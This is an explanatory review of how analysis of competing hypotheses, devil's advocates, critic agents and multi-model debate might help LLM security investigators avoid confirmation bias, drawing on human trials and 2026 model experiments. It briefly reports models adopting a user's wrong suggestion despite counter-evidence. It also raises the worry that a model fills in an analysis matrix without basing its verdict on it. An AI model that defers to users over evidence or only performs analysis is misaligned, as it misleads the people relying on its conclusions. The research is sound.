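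Analysts record every hypothesis in a fixed form with fields for supporting evidence, counter-evidence and predictions. For each hypothesis, they must enter at least one item of counter-evidence or state that they found none. A separate model then rates the hypotheses on qualities such as the balance of evidence and how distinct each one is from its rivals. Code combines those ratings with the number of analysts that reached each hypothesis.

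Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents. The faulty file was among its top three hypotheses in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools, but the system cost about eight and a half times as much. Two engineers judged the explanations, and one accepted a top-three hypothesis in 9 cases while the other did so in 4. The system differed from the single agent in many ways at once, so the comparison can't show what the counter-evidence rule contributed. An analyst can also satisfy the rule by doing a cursory search and writing "none found".

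The evidence for isolating the reporter's theory is more specific, but it comes from individual cases. In one, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp and, in some repeated runs, drove onto it. The truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched off its search for ground it could not drive on. The reporter had noticed the extra speed but blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter's theory, while an analyst that knew about the extra speed but not the theory found the cause. In another case, however, only the agent that received the reporter's theory produced a hypothesis that both engineers gave full marks, so discarding the theory would have been a mistake.

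A security team could use the same arrangement. If a colleague has attached a note to the database alert saying "probably the new backup", one call would test the note while the others received only the details of the transfer. Using the system's ranking would be riskier. It placed the correct explanation of the ramp failure third, apparently because only one analyst had found it, so theft proposed by one call could rank below an unrecorded copy proposed by several. Across incidents, the system's scores also had almost no correlation with the engineers' ratings (0.02), so the team can't use them as the probability of attack that the rule for closing alerts requires.

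### A devil's advocate, in the same context or a fresh one

Suppose the investigator now proposes to close the database alert as an unrecorded copy. A devil's advocate could receive this prompt:

> The proposed verdict is that the activity was harmless and that an administrator made the copy without recording it. The records and the queries that produced them are attached. Argue that the verdict is wrong. Either cite a record that contradicts it, or name one missing record that could change it and write the query that would find it. If you can do neither, answer "no objection".

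A useful reply would be that there is no evidence any administrator was working on the server that night, and it would include a query for the sessions between 01:30 and 02:30. The reply helps only if some part of the system then runs the query.

The builder can put this prompt at the end of the investigator's own context, so that the model attacks a verdict it has just argued for. The model may then stick to a wrong verdict, or change its verdict for no good reason. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) reports that once a model is confident in an answer, it cannot produce new ideas by reflecting on it, even when the answer is wrong, and calls this "degeneration of thought". Under one of the self-checking methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested, 74 of the model's 95 changes of verdict came without any new record.

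In a fresh context, the advocate gets the verdict and the records but not the reasoning that connects them, so it has no argument to continue. The adversary in Tsegai and colleagues' own system works this way and runs no searches itself. An advocate set up like this may waste effort on objections the investigator has already dealt with. It also depends on the investigator's choice of records. If it sees only "no results", it can't tell that the investigator misspelled the server's name, which is why the prompt above includes the queries.

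Even with a fresh context, a model whose only task is to object can always fall back on an empty objection, such as that the account might be compromised. A judge that receives this objection for every alert will either ignore it or escalate everything. Requiring each objection to name a specific record or query makes empty ones easier to spot, and allowing "no objection" means the model doesn't have to invent one. A builder who is worried only about wrong closures can also call the advocate only for benign verdicts. The advocate then can't persuade the investigator not to escalate a real attack, though each mistaken objection may take up an analyst's time.

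### Slack's Critic

Slack's current investigator includes a milder kind of opponent, a Critic agent that checks other agents' findings. A Director agent asks questions, and four Expert agents each search their own data sources for answers. According to Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, the Critic runs on a stronger model than the Experts and gives every finding a credibility score from 0 to 1. A finding needs several sources and no contradictory signs to score 0.9 or more, while one that lacks evidence or is based on a misreading of it scores below 0.3.

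Of 170,000 findings, 38% fell into the top band and 15% into the bottom one. About a quarter scored below 0.5, the threshold for "plausible". These figures show how often the Critic objects but not how often it is right.

The Critic can look up any query an Expert ran, its result, and the tools the Expert had. It can't search the logs itself, but rereading a query can reveal that evidence is missing. In one investigation, set off by a developer installing a package, the Critic noted that an Expert had used the wrong field name and searched the wrong path. The Critic also lists up to three gaps in the evidence, and the Director can send the Experts to fill them.

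Slack also gives an example of evidence that was given too little weight. An Expert concluded that a process handled its credentials securely, but the Critic found one of them visible on a command line, and the Director turned the investigation towards it. The command that had raised the alert was legitimate, so an investigation that stopped there would have missed the weakness. This is a single case chosen by the system's builders, and the weakness was not an attack.

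The design could weaken the Critic because every agent reads the Director's journal, which contains the Director's working theories. In the package example, the Director recorded "false positive" in the journal as a preliminary assessment more than five minutes before it recorded its review of the Experts' findings. The Critic is therefore less independent than an advocate that sees only the evidence, and Slack warns that sharing too much between agents encourages confirmation bias.

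The Critic also assembles a timeline from the credible findings and removes those that conflict with the wider story. This is a sensible way to remove invented findings, but a genuine record can also conflict with a mistaken story. For example, if the story is that the activity was a backup, a login from abroad won't fit. The Critic has instructions to report inconsistencies as gaps, and the outcome of the investigation may depend on whether it treats the login as a gap or as an error.

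### Debate, with a vote or a judge

The fourth design replaces the single opponent with several investigators. Its common form comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). To limit computation, Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of a model and two rounds of debate. Unlike a vote, debate can produce an answer that none of the copies started with.

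*Encouraging Divergent Thinking* added opposing roles and a judge in the same month. One debater gives an answer, and a second has instructions to disagree and offer its own. After each round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If the debaters reach the round limit first, the judge picks the final answer from the whole exchange. The method worked best when the debaters disagreed moderately. The judge tended to favour a debater that ran on the same model as the judge.

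For the database alert, three copies would each write a verdict, and the second round could use this prompt:

> Here are the verdicts and reasons of two other investigators. Where you disagree with them, name the record that decides the matter. Change your verdict only if a record justifies the change, and cite that record. If no record decides the matter, write the query that would.

The record is needed because the copies may agree with each other too easily. Du and colleagues found their models rather "agreeable", perhaps because of how developers train them to follow instructions. Their prompts told each copy to consider the others' opinions, and wording that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

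Debate is better at correcting misread evidence than at finding missing evidence. The early experiments used questions such as how many gems are in a chest, given the number of diamonds and how the numbers of other stones relate to it. The question contains everything needed for the answer, so rereading it is enough to correct a mistake. An alert may not contain everything needed for a verdict, and three copies of a model that share one set of records can agree on a verdict that another record would overturn. The copies therefore need to run searches, preferably in different sources, or a judge needs to be able to order a search.

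Even if all three copies of the model weigh the evidence perfectly and each names the most likely explanation, their final vote will close the alert as an unrecorded copy, despite the one-in-five chance of theft. Debate would not correct this, because the models have not misjudged the evidence.

A judge can apply the rule for closing alerts instead:

> Decide whether the records make theft unlikely enough to close this alert, given that a missed theft costs a thousand times as much as a human check. If they do not, order the one search that would help most, or escalate. Do not decide which explanation is most likely.

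## Experiments with human analysts

There was very little proof that ACH worked when Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that American law has required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques since 2004, and that a 2009 government handbook called ACH highly effective without citing any evidence.

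In the earliest experiment, around 1999, Robert Folker, an air force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that he found a significant advantage for ACH, but *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) called the same results mixed, because the method helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another.

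### Sixty facts about an explosion

Cheikes and colleagues then ran their own trial to test whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A journal published the trial four years later as *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008).

The participants were 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They had to judge whether a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa was caused by a crewman ramming the powder in too hard, a spark from friction, or a device planted by a sailor. They received 60 items of evidence in four batches, and after each batch they divided 100 points among the three causes. Twelve participants learned ACH from a tutorial and scored every item against every cause as they read. The other twelve read the evidence without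 scoring it and filled in a matrix at the end.

The experimenters chose the evidence so that the early batches favoured ramming and the device, while the complete set favoured friction. Both groups still rated ramming above friction at the end, by 36 points to 32 in the ACH group and 43 to 29 in the other. The smaller gap with ACH could easily be due to chance, since ratings varied widely from person to person. Participants may also have had good reasons to weigh the evidence differently from the experimenters.

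To measure bias, Cheikes and colleagues correlated each person's confidence in a cause with how favourably that person rated the next batch of evidence for it. Among people with no experience of analysis, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among experienced analysts it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that was not significant. ACH seemed to reduce bias in novices but not in the professionals it was designed for. However, the result for novices is much less secure than it looks, because it compares seven people with five and the significance test counted each person nine times.

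The trial is more informative about how the bias works. Only 14 of 984 ratings pointed in the opposite direction from the experimenters' own. People saw which cause a piece of evidence counted against, but gave the evidence too little weight if they favoured that cause. A model investigator makes the same kind of mistake when it finds a foreign login and explains it away. A matrix does not prevent this, because whoever fills it in still chooses the weights.

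### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested accuracy directly, with 50 British intelligence analysts who had 14 months' experience on average. Half took a half-day ACH course and then had to follow the method's eight steps. The other half could work however they liked and took the course afterwards. Dhami, Belton and Mandel later examined the same 50 analysts' written working in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), so the two papers describe one experiment.

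The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned twelve facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke. They also learned what share of each tribe had each characteristic. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8% for the Acanda, 15% for the Bango, 46% for the Conda and 31% for the Dengo.

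| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
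| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |

ACH did improve one skill, rating how useful each fact was. In the ACH group, these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But the analysts who rated the facts well were no more accurate than the rest of the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the method trains people to compare each fact against all the hypotheses, but gives them only a crude rule for combining the facts.

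They also conclude that ACH did slight harm, which is a little too strong because the differences in the last two rows of the table were not statistically significant. Both groups did badly. Random numbers would have produced an average error of 33 points.

Part of the problem is the method itself. Suppose an analyst puts a mark against a tribe for each of the man's characteristics that fewer than half its members share. The Acanda, Bango and Conda then tie with five marks each, and the Dengo, who are the second most probable, come last with seven. Ties did appear in 20 of the 25 rankings from the ACH group, compared with 3 of the 16 from the others. More precise scoring would not have solved this, because without the population shares even Bayes' rule would put the Acanda first at 36%, when their real probability is 8%.

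An investigator that ignores base rates overestimates how likely rare explanations are. Attacks are a rare cause of security alerts, so ignoring base rates would tend to produce false alarms rather than premature conclusions that an alert is benign.

The analysts who took the course also departed from the method. Only 5 of the 25 counted just the evidence against each tribe, as the course had taught, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. Only one applied the scoring scale consistently from fact to fact. Of the 25 analysts who did not take the course, 14 also drew a matrix with hypotheses in columns. The experiment therefore compared a loose version of ACH with something that often resembled it, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

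Simple statistical methods improved accuracy far more than the training did. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaged them across all 50 analysts, the error fell from 23 points to 9. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts. Some of that benefit is an artefact, since averaging random numbers also reduced their error by pulling extreme values towards the middle. But only averaging real answers improved the ranking of the tribes.

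### Later trials

The tribe problem gave analysts exact figures they could trust. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2023) gave 227 participants less certain evidence, and ACH still did not make their probabilities more coherent.

*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) tested the layout of the matrix on 161 people. Putting hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns reduced confirmation bias. Heuer's arrangement, which is the reverse, did not, and neither did a paragraph of text. This is a problem for the theory, because Heuer thought the matrix was perhaps the most valuable part of the procedure. But it is one experiment, and it should be repeated before anyone redesigns a tool around it.

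One of two experiments from law, *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2020), gave 191 law students a case with one main suspect. Some students read about ACH and the rest read about bias in general. Each student could then ask 6 of 24 questions, of which 12 were about incriminating information and 12 about exonerating information. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions, so there was no bias against the suspect for ACH to correct. The students also did not seem to apply ACH properly, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method works.

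In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 participants, mostly psychologists and psychology students, to assess the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse on behalf of the defence, the prosecution or the court. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the allegation than those working for the prosecution did, and ACH made no significant difference to this bias. However, the comparison group followed standard German practice, which already requires experts to consider and try to reject alternative hypotheses. The trial therefore tested only whether a matrix adds anything to that practice, so it can't show whether considering alternatives helps.

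Otzipka and Volbert also cite an earlier trial of the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff. It used a case based on pre-war intelligence about Iraqi weapons. The method did not significantly change how many participants showed confirmation bias or gave evidence undue weight because of its position in the sequence. The possibility of deception influenced how credible participants found the information more than any other factor did.

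*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might be useful. David Mandel co-wrote the review and worked on several of the experiments. But the law trials came from other research groups, and their results are no more encouraging.

### Are the trials a fair test?

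Defenders of ACH can object that a tutorial or a half-day course is not enough to learn a skill, and that a puzzle about tribes is nothing like an intelligence problem. Real evidence is plentiful, ambiguous and sometimes false, and analysts are not given a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues and Dhami and colleagues accept that their task was artificial, but reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one.

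That reply is only partly convincing. A matrix is supposed to help people keep track of more evidence than they can remember, and they may not need one for twelve facts on a page. The battleship trial is better evidence on this point, because its sixty items included conflicting expert testimony. ACH did not help the experienced analysts there either, but the trial was tiny. The complaint about training is also weaker than it looks. Dhami and colleagues cite a study of army intelligence officers who resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions, and such resistance limits how well a method works in practice.

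A stronger objection is that the tribe and battleship trials gave participants the list of hypotheses. Heuer's first step is to think of every explanation worth examining, so these trials could not show whether it helps to think of theft when everyone else is thinking of backups. Only the law students chose which evidence to collect, so the trials also provide very little information about missing evidence. None of them made one kind of mistake a thousand times worse than the other. The trials are good grounds for doubting that scoring a given set of evidence in a matrix makes people more accurate, but they don't settle whether requiring more explanations and more searches would prevent cases from being closed wrongly.

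### Assigned and authentic dissent

Telling people to consider the other side has had mixed results. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, who asked people to imagine how they would have responded if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. This made them less inclined to dismiss evidence they disagreed with. But Otzipka and Volbert describe experiments in which mock expert witnesses still favored the side that had hired them, even when told to consider information for and against a witness's statement or given three alternative scenarios to read. It may be harder to give a token response to a question about one specific record than to a general instruction to be fair.

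Evidence on devil's advocates is more favourable. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on decision-making found that people generally made better decisions after a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's recommendation than after hearing only the expert.

A critic may help most by bringing in new evidence. In *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task*, people tried to discover a hidden rule by playing cards and seeing which ones fitted. A partner who acted as a critic more than doubled the rate at which they found it. In one experiment everybody had a partner, so merely having a partner can't explain the improvement. The critics apparently helped by playing cards that revealed more about the rule, and perhaps also by making the players less sure of themselves. Telling players to try to disprove their own ideas worked about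 as well as a critic, and combining the two worked no better than either alone.

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a group member who sincerely held a minority view with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated more and better thinking in the rest of the group than any of the three, even the version in which the group knew that the advocate really held the view. One plausible explanation is that people don't feel they have to answer an objection that somebody was assigned to raise.

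Dhami and colleagues describe a small experiment by Convertino and colleagues that fits with this. Nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. With so few groups, this is only weak evidence that real differences of opinion matter more than the matrix.

### What carries over to a model

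All the faults in the arithmetic also affect language models. A model that follows the scoring rule perfectly will still get a three-way tie on the tribe problem and ignore the population shares.

Human lapses in following the procedure are easier to fix, because code can enforce it. There is a little evidence that consistent scoring helps. Of the five analysts who scored the tribe evidence consistently, four chose the right tribe, compared with 9 of the 29 who scored it inconsistently. Five people are too few to rely on, and the consistent analysts may have been better at the task anyway.

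More worryingly, a model might fill in the matrix without using it to reach a verdict. Nine of the 25 analysts in the ACH group reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, even though they had filled them in by hand. A model has probably seen many descriptions and examples of ACH in training, and it may have learned what a finished analysis looks like without learning to base its verdict on the ratings. A builder can test for this by changing one decisive rating and checking whether the verdict changes too.

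It is unclear whether a model is more like the novices in the battleship trial, who seemed to benefit, or the professionals, who did not. Averaging is more likely to work for models too, because it cancels out errors that differ from one person to the next. But copies of one model are likely to share many of their errors, and averaging can't remove those.

A model instructed to object is an assigned devil's advocate. It may avoid part of the social problem, because the judge need not know the objection was assigned. But two investigators that search separately and reach different verdicts are closer to authentic dissent. They will disagree about some alerts and not others, so their disagreements help show which alerts need another look.

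## Controlled experiments on how models test hypotheses

In most of the experiments on people, the experimenters supplied the evidence and the participants only had to weigh it. A model running an investigation also has to choose what to look up. Several controlled experiments from 2026 leave that choice to the model and compare its conclusion with a known answer, so they can distinguish a model that never found the decisive evidence from one that found it and still got the answer wrong.

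### A guessing game with numbers

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 cannot find out that the guess is wrong, because that set fits both the guess and the real rule. The six people whose first answer was right had proposed about 1.8 sets that contradicted their guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first answer was wrong.

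Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues adapted the game for language models in *Failing to Falsify* (2026). The model might receive −9, 55, −71, which fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest" and several other rules. In each of 45 rounds, it guesses the hidden rule, proposes three new numbers and learns whether they fit. The researchers ran 80 games in each of eleven configurations, using eight models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the models played both with and without extended reasoning (a long passage of working before each answer).

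With plain instructions, every configuration ran more confirming tests than disconfirming ones. The ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 across configurations, and the model found the rule in 6% to 73% of games.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts from psychology. In the first, they told the model to pick a feature of the previous example and test numbers with the opposite feature. In the second, they told it to look for two complementary rules at once, one for sets that fit and one for sets that don't.

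| Share of games in which the model found the rule | Plain prompt | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with extended reasoning (6 configurations) | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Average without it (5 configurations) | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B without it | 33% | 36% | 10% |

The paper's main result, an increase from 42% to 56%, averages the two prompts over only the configurations with extended reasoning. Without extended reasoning, the two-rule prompt made results worse on average. Qwen3-32B's first guess was correct in 10% of games, down from 23%, and it never found the rule in the remaining games, despite running 45 tests in each. It ran disconfirming tests nearly as often as before, so it probably had trouble learning from the results.

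The success measure is also generous compared with an investigation, where the investigator has to stop at the right answer. A game counts as a success if any of the model's guesses was right, even if the model later abandoned it.

### Is disconfirmation what helps?

Configurations that made more disconfirming tests generally found more rules, but some results don't fit the simple explanation that disconfirming tests cause success. Extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% but lowered its ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests from 0.50 to 0.14.

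A side experiment is more relevant to analysis of competing hypotheses, because the models received a list of twelve candidate rules and only had to identify the right one, using four tests. The opposites prompt roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger Qwen3 models, but one stayed at 79% success and the other rose only from 77% to 79%. The smallest model improved from 69% to 78%. This is weak evidence, because four tests leave little room for a better strategy to help, but it suggests that once a model has a list of rival explanations, prompting it to disconfirm its favourite may add little.

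Confirming tests are not necessarily a sign of bias. In a 1987 paper cited by Jhaveri and colleagues, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that a confirming test can refute a guess if the true rule is narrower than the guess. The rules in the number game are mostly broad, which favours disconfirming tests. In a security investigation, however, searching for a backup job is a confirming test of the backup explanation, and finding no job is strong evidence against it. A prompt for an investigator should therefore ask for searches whose results would differ between explanations, whether or not the model expects them to support the explanation it favours.

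Training can partly replace the prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on tests it had proposed under the opposites prompt, and its success rate with the plain prompt rose from 41% to 64%. On a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, the training raised its success rate from 57% to 77%. The original model reached 86% when given an opposites prompt for that puzzle.

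### When the user suggests a wrong answer

The number game has no documents to search, so it can't separate a failure to find evidence from a failure to read it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built an experiment that can separate the two. Their agents answered questions about invented people and events by searching small collections of short documents. For a question about who wrote a book, three documents might support the right author and three a wrong one. The documents supporting the right answer were first-hand records from the time, and those supporting the wrong one came later.

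In one version, the user added a wrong suggestion: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure". The agent could make up to eight calls, each of which ran a search or opened a document. Xiao and Yu had labelled every document in advance, so they could record whether the search results included a document with evidence for the right answer, whether the agent opened it, and what the agent then concluded.

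Of the nine models with usable results, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were about as accurate with the wrong suggestion as without it. The other six were 15 to 44 percentage points less accurate with it, for different reasons.

**Failure to retrieve.** Searches by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna returned a document supporting the right answer in 76% of trials without the suggestion and 21% with it. The suggested name appeared in 14% of Luna's queries without the suggestion and 79% with it. The search tool matched keywords, so queries with the wrong name tended to return documents about the wrong person, just as an investigator's log search for "backup" will mostly return entries about backups. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem. The experiment can't separate this effect of wording from a preference for the suggested answer, but either way the model finds less evidence for the right one.

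With the suggestion, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next still got counter-evidence in its search results in 66% of trials, compared with 76% without it. But it opened a document containing counter-evidence in only 26% of trials with the suggestion, compared with 58% without it.

**Failure to use counter-evidence.** Z.AI's GLM-5 opened counter-evidence about as often with the suggestion as without it. Among the trials where it did, it still appeared to adopt the wrong answer in a quarter of those with the suggestion and 1% of those without. The corresponding rates were 45% and 23% for MiniMax M2.5, and 18% and 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

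An investigator misses evidence when it fails to retrieve or open the source. More searching won't necessarily help if the investigator has opened the source but given the evidence too little weight.

### Two instructions, with opposite effects

Xiao and Yu then tested two one-sentence additions to the instructions of six models that had received the wrong suggestion. The first told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The second told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

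| Model | Main failure | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion | Accuracy, told to seek counter-evidence | Trials in which it opened counter-evidence, same instruction | Accuracy, told to read both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retrieve | 42.0 | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | Use | 21.2 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Retrieve | 43.5 | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | Open | 34.0 | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 |
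| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | None detected | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Use | 21.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 |

For Sol, Luna and Qwen3-Next, accuracy and the share of trials in which they opened counter-evidence rose by about the same amount, as one would expect if missing evidence was the problem. GLM-5's accuracy rose just as much, but it opened hardly any more counter-evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used the documents. Its accuracy also rose by more than the suggestion had lowered it, so the instruction probably corrected other errors too.

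MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. The cause is unknown, but this result alone shows that a model can see counter-evidence without using it. A security team that checked only whether its investigator had opened the relevant records would have counted the instruction as a success.

For every model that improved, the instruction to seek counter-evidence helped more than the instruction to read both sides. This may be partly because the second instruction asks the agent to read a source for each candidate it has seen, which doesn't give it another side to read if its searches have returned only one candidate. An instruction to review the evidence for every explanation has the same weakness if the agent has not yet listed theft as a possible explanation.

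Xiao and Yu call these instruction tests exploratory. The tests also can't show that models are biased towards their own ideas, because the harmful hypothesis came from a user and the models may have deferred to the user. When the models had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the change in accuracy ranged from −6 to +9.5 points, and the only detectable change was an improvement. This is mildly reassuring for an investigator that forms its own first impression. But a model has no grounds for a guess about an invented author, so it may give up that guess more easily than it would give up an expectation that night-time transfers are backups.

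### What earlier work does to a search

The same project provides some support for running a devil's advocate in a fresh context. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier steps that followed a dead end, then told them to continue. With no earlier steps, Qwen3-Next always reached the productive line of search. It did so in 87% of trials after ten irrelevant steps and in 23.5% after ten dead-end steps. Dead-end steps also reduced success more than irrelevant steps in seven other models, but by only 4 to 17 percentage points.

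The results did not detectably change when the instructions described the earlier work as somebody else's instead of the agent's own. Telling a devil's advocate that a colleague did the investigation therefore probably won't help much if the advocate still reads every step. Leaving the steps out is more likely to help.

Nine models also adopted the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points, when the search results put the document supporting it before the one supporting the right answer. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten tested. The two conditions differed in more than document order, but the comparison supports collecting all the records first and then using a separate call to judge them.

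### Meeting the decisive evidence and missing it

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the failure to use evidence. The study simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or an external signal that was permanently on. An agent could run about 30 experiments, such as turning a gene up or down, and observe the effect on three traits. It had to name the fault and then propose a treatment.

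The models were better at treating organisms than at diagnosing them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 medium-difficulty organisms to health, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. Similarly, a model can correctly close a harmless alert for a bad reason, so a correct verdict doesn't show that its reasoning was sound.

Gogleva and colleagues knew exactly how each organism worked, so they could calculate which experiments would separate the true fault from its rivals. Across seven models, 24.1% of the agents' experiments did so, slightly more than the 19.2% expected from choosing at random. In 91% of sessions, the agent ran at least one such experiment before its diagnosis, usually with time for many more afterwards, but diagnosis accuracy in those sessions was only 0.30.

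Running more experiments didn't help either. Sessions in which a model ran more experiments than it usually did ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest.

To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models records from earlier sessions, with varying amounts of help.

| What the model received | Correct answers, from worst to best model |
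|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible causes and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| A full record, two possible causes and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| A full record and two possible causes | 51–74% |
| A full record only | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it correctly if they knew what result each cause would produce. They did much worse when they had to work that out themselves. The worst model did about as well as random guessing between the two possible causes, with almost no answers of "undetermined".

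This is a problem for analysis of competing hypotheses, because every cell in the matrix depends on a prediction of how likely a finding would be under an explanation. Filling in the matrix forces the model to compare the explanations, but it doesn't make the predictions accurate.

Log records should be easier for a model to predict than invented genes. Its training data includes a great deal about backups, so it doesn't have to work out from experiments that a scheduled backup normally leaves a job record. The accuracy figures for simulated organisms therefore won't carry over to alerts. But the same weakness may appear where the prediction depends on local facts, such as whether a company's backup software records its jobs on a particular server. A security team could write down those predictions for its most common alerts, and the model would then have the easier task in the table's second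 row.

Models also read too much into uninformative results. When both causes predicted nearly the same outcome, the correct answer was "undetermined", but the models gave it only 30% to 53% of the time. Instead, they usually chose the cause whose prediction was numerically closer to the result. In the database alert, a model that did this would count the archive tool as a sign of theft. Code can guard against this by treating nearly equal ratings as a tie.

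Successful agents had usually turned the faulty gene both up and down. Agents diagnosed the fault in 71% of the sessions where they did this, compared with 4% of those where they turned the gene in only one direction. The contrast may make the evidence clearer, or agents that already suspect the right gene may test it more thoroughly. A similar check for an alert would be to compare nights when the suspected backup job ran with nights when it did not.

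### Listing explanations compared with asking questions

All these experiments let the model gather new evidence. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* also measures what happens when the model only thinks about alternatives. The test used 100 repair problems from technical forums. A separate model call played the user and answered questions using the original discussion. Another call graded each diagnosis from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the reported cause.

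A direct answer scored 67.3 on average. A version that compared competing explanations before answering, but could not ask questions, scored 67.5. Letting it ask questions raised the score to 72.8, and the full system, which also challenged its leading explanation, reached 79.2. Tree of thoughts scored only 61.5, although it could also ask questions and listed the most explanations.

Comparison alone produced no gain, which is evidence against the simplest form of alternative-explanation prompting, in which the model lists rival explanations and then concludes from what it already knows. This result fits the side experiment with the number game, where disconfirmation added little once there was a list of candidates. But the margins of error are wide, at about eight points either way for the direct answer, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

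The full system's lead over the version that only asked questions is also uncertain, because their margins of error overlap. But it led by similar amounts, 6.2 and 7.7 points, when two other models ran the investigation. The number of questions doesn't seem to explain the lead, since the full system asked 5.2 on average and a simpler method that always asked five scored 72.3.

In an ablation, removing the step for identifying what finding would weaken the leading explanation lowered the score from 79.2 to 74.0. This is some of the more direct evidence for a devil's advocate, but the step also produces questions for the user, so part of the benefit may come from new evidence in the answers. Removing the numerical updates to each hypothesis's weight lowered the score by only 0.7 points. That should not count as evidence against Bayes' rule, because the weights were rough estimates and the system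 did not use them alone to choose its answer.

The system was fairly resistant to misleading suggestions. When the user offered a plausible but wrong guess, its average on ten cases fell from 80 to 76, and it adopted the guess in two of them. Ten cases are too few to compare it with the agents that Xiao and Yu tested.

### How analysis of competing hypotheses compared with other techniques

None of these experiments tested analysis of competing hypotheses as a complete procedure. The closest is the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, which includes the method in a library of twelve techniques but gives no separate score for any of them, so it provides no evidence that the method is better or worse than its alternatives.

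It does show how the whole library performed on 146 cases about computer outages, the subject closest to security. On these cases, access to the library raised the ratings of ten models and lowered those of five. The changes ranged from a gain of 51 points for Kimi K2.6 to a loss of 27 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, modest compared with the 382-point gap between the best and worst models without the library. Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost 60 points overall but only 17 on outages. Most of its decline came from scientific cases, where each model had to submit a single hypothesis.

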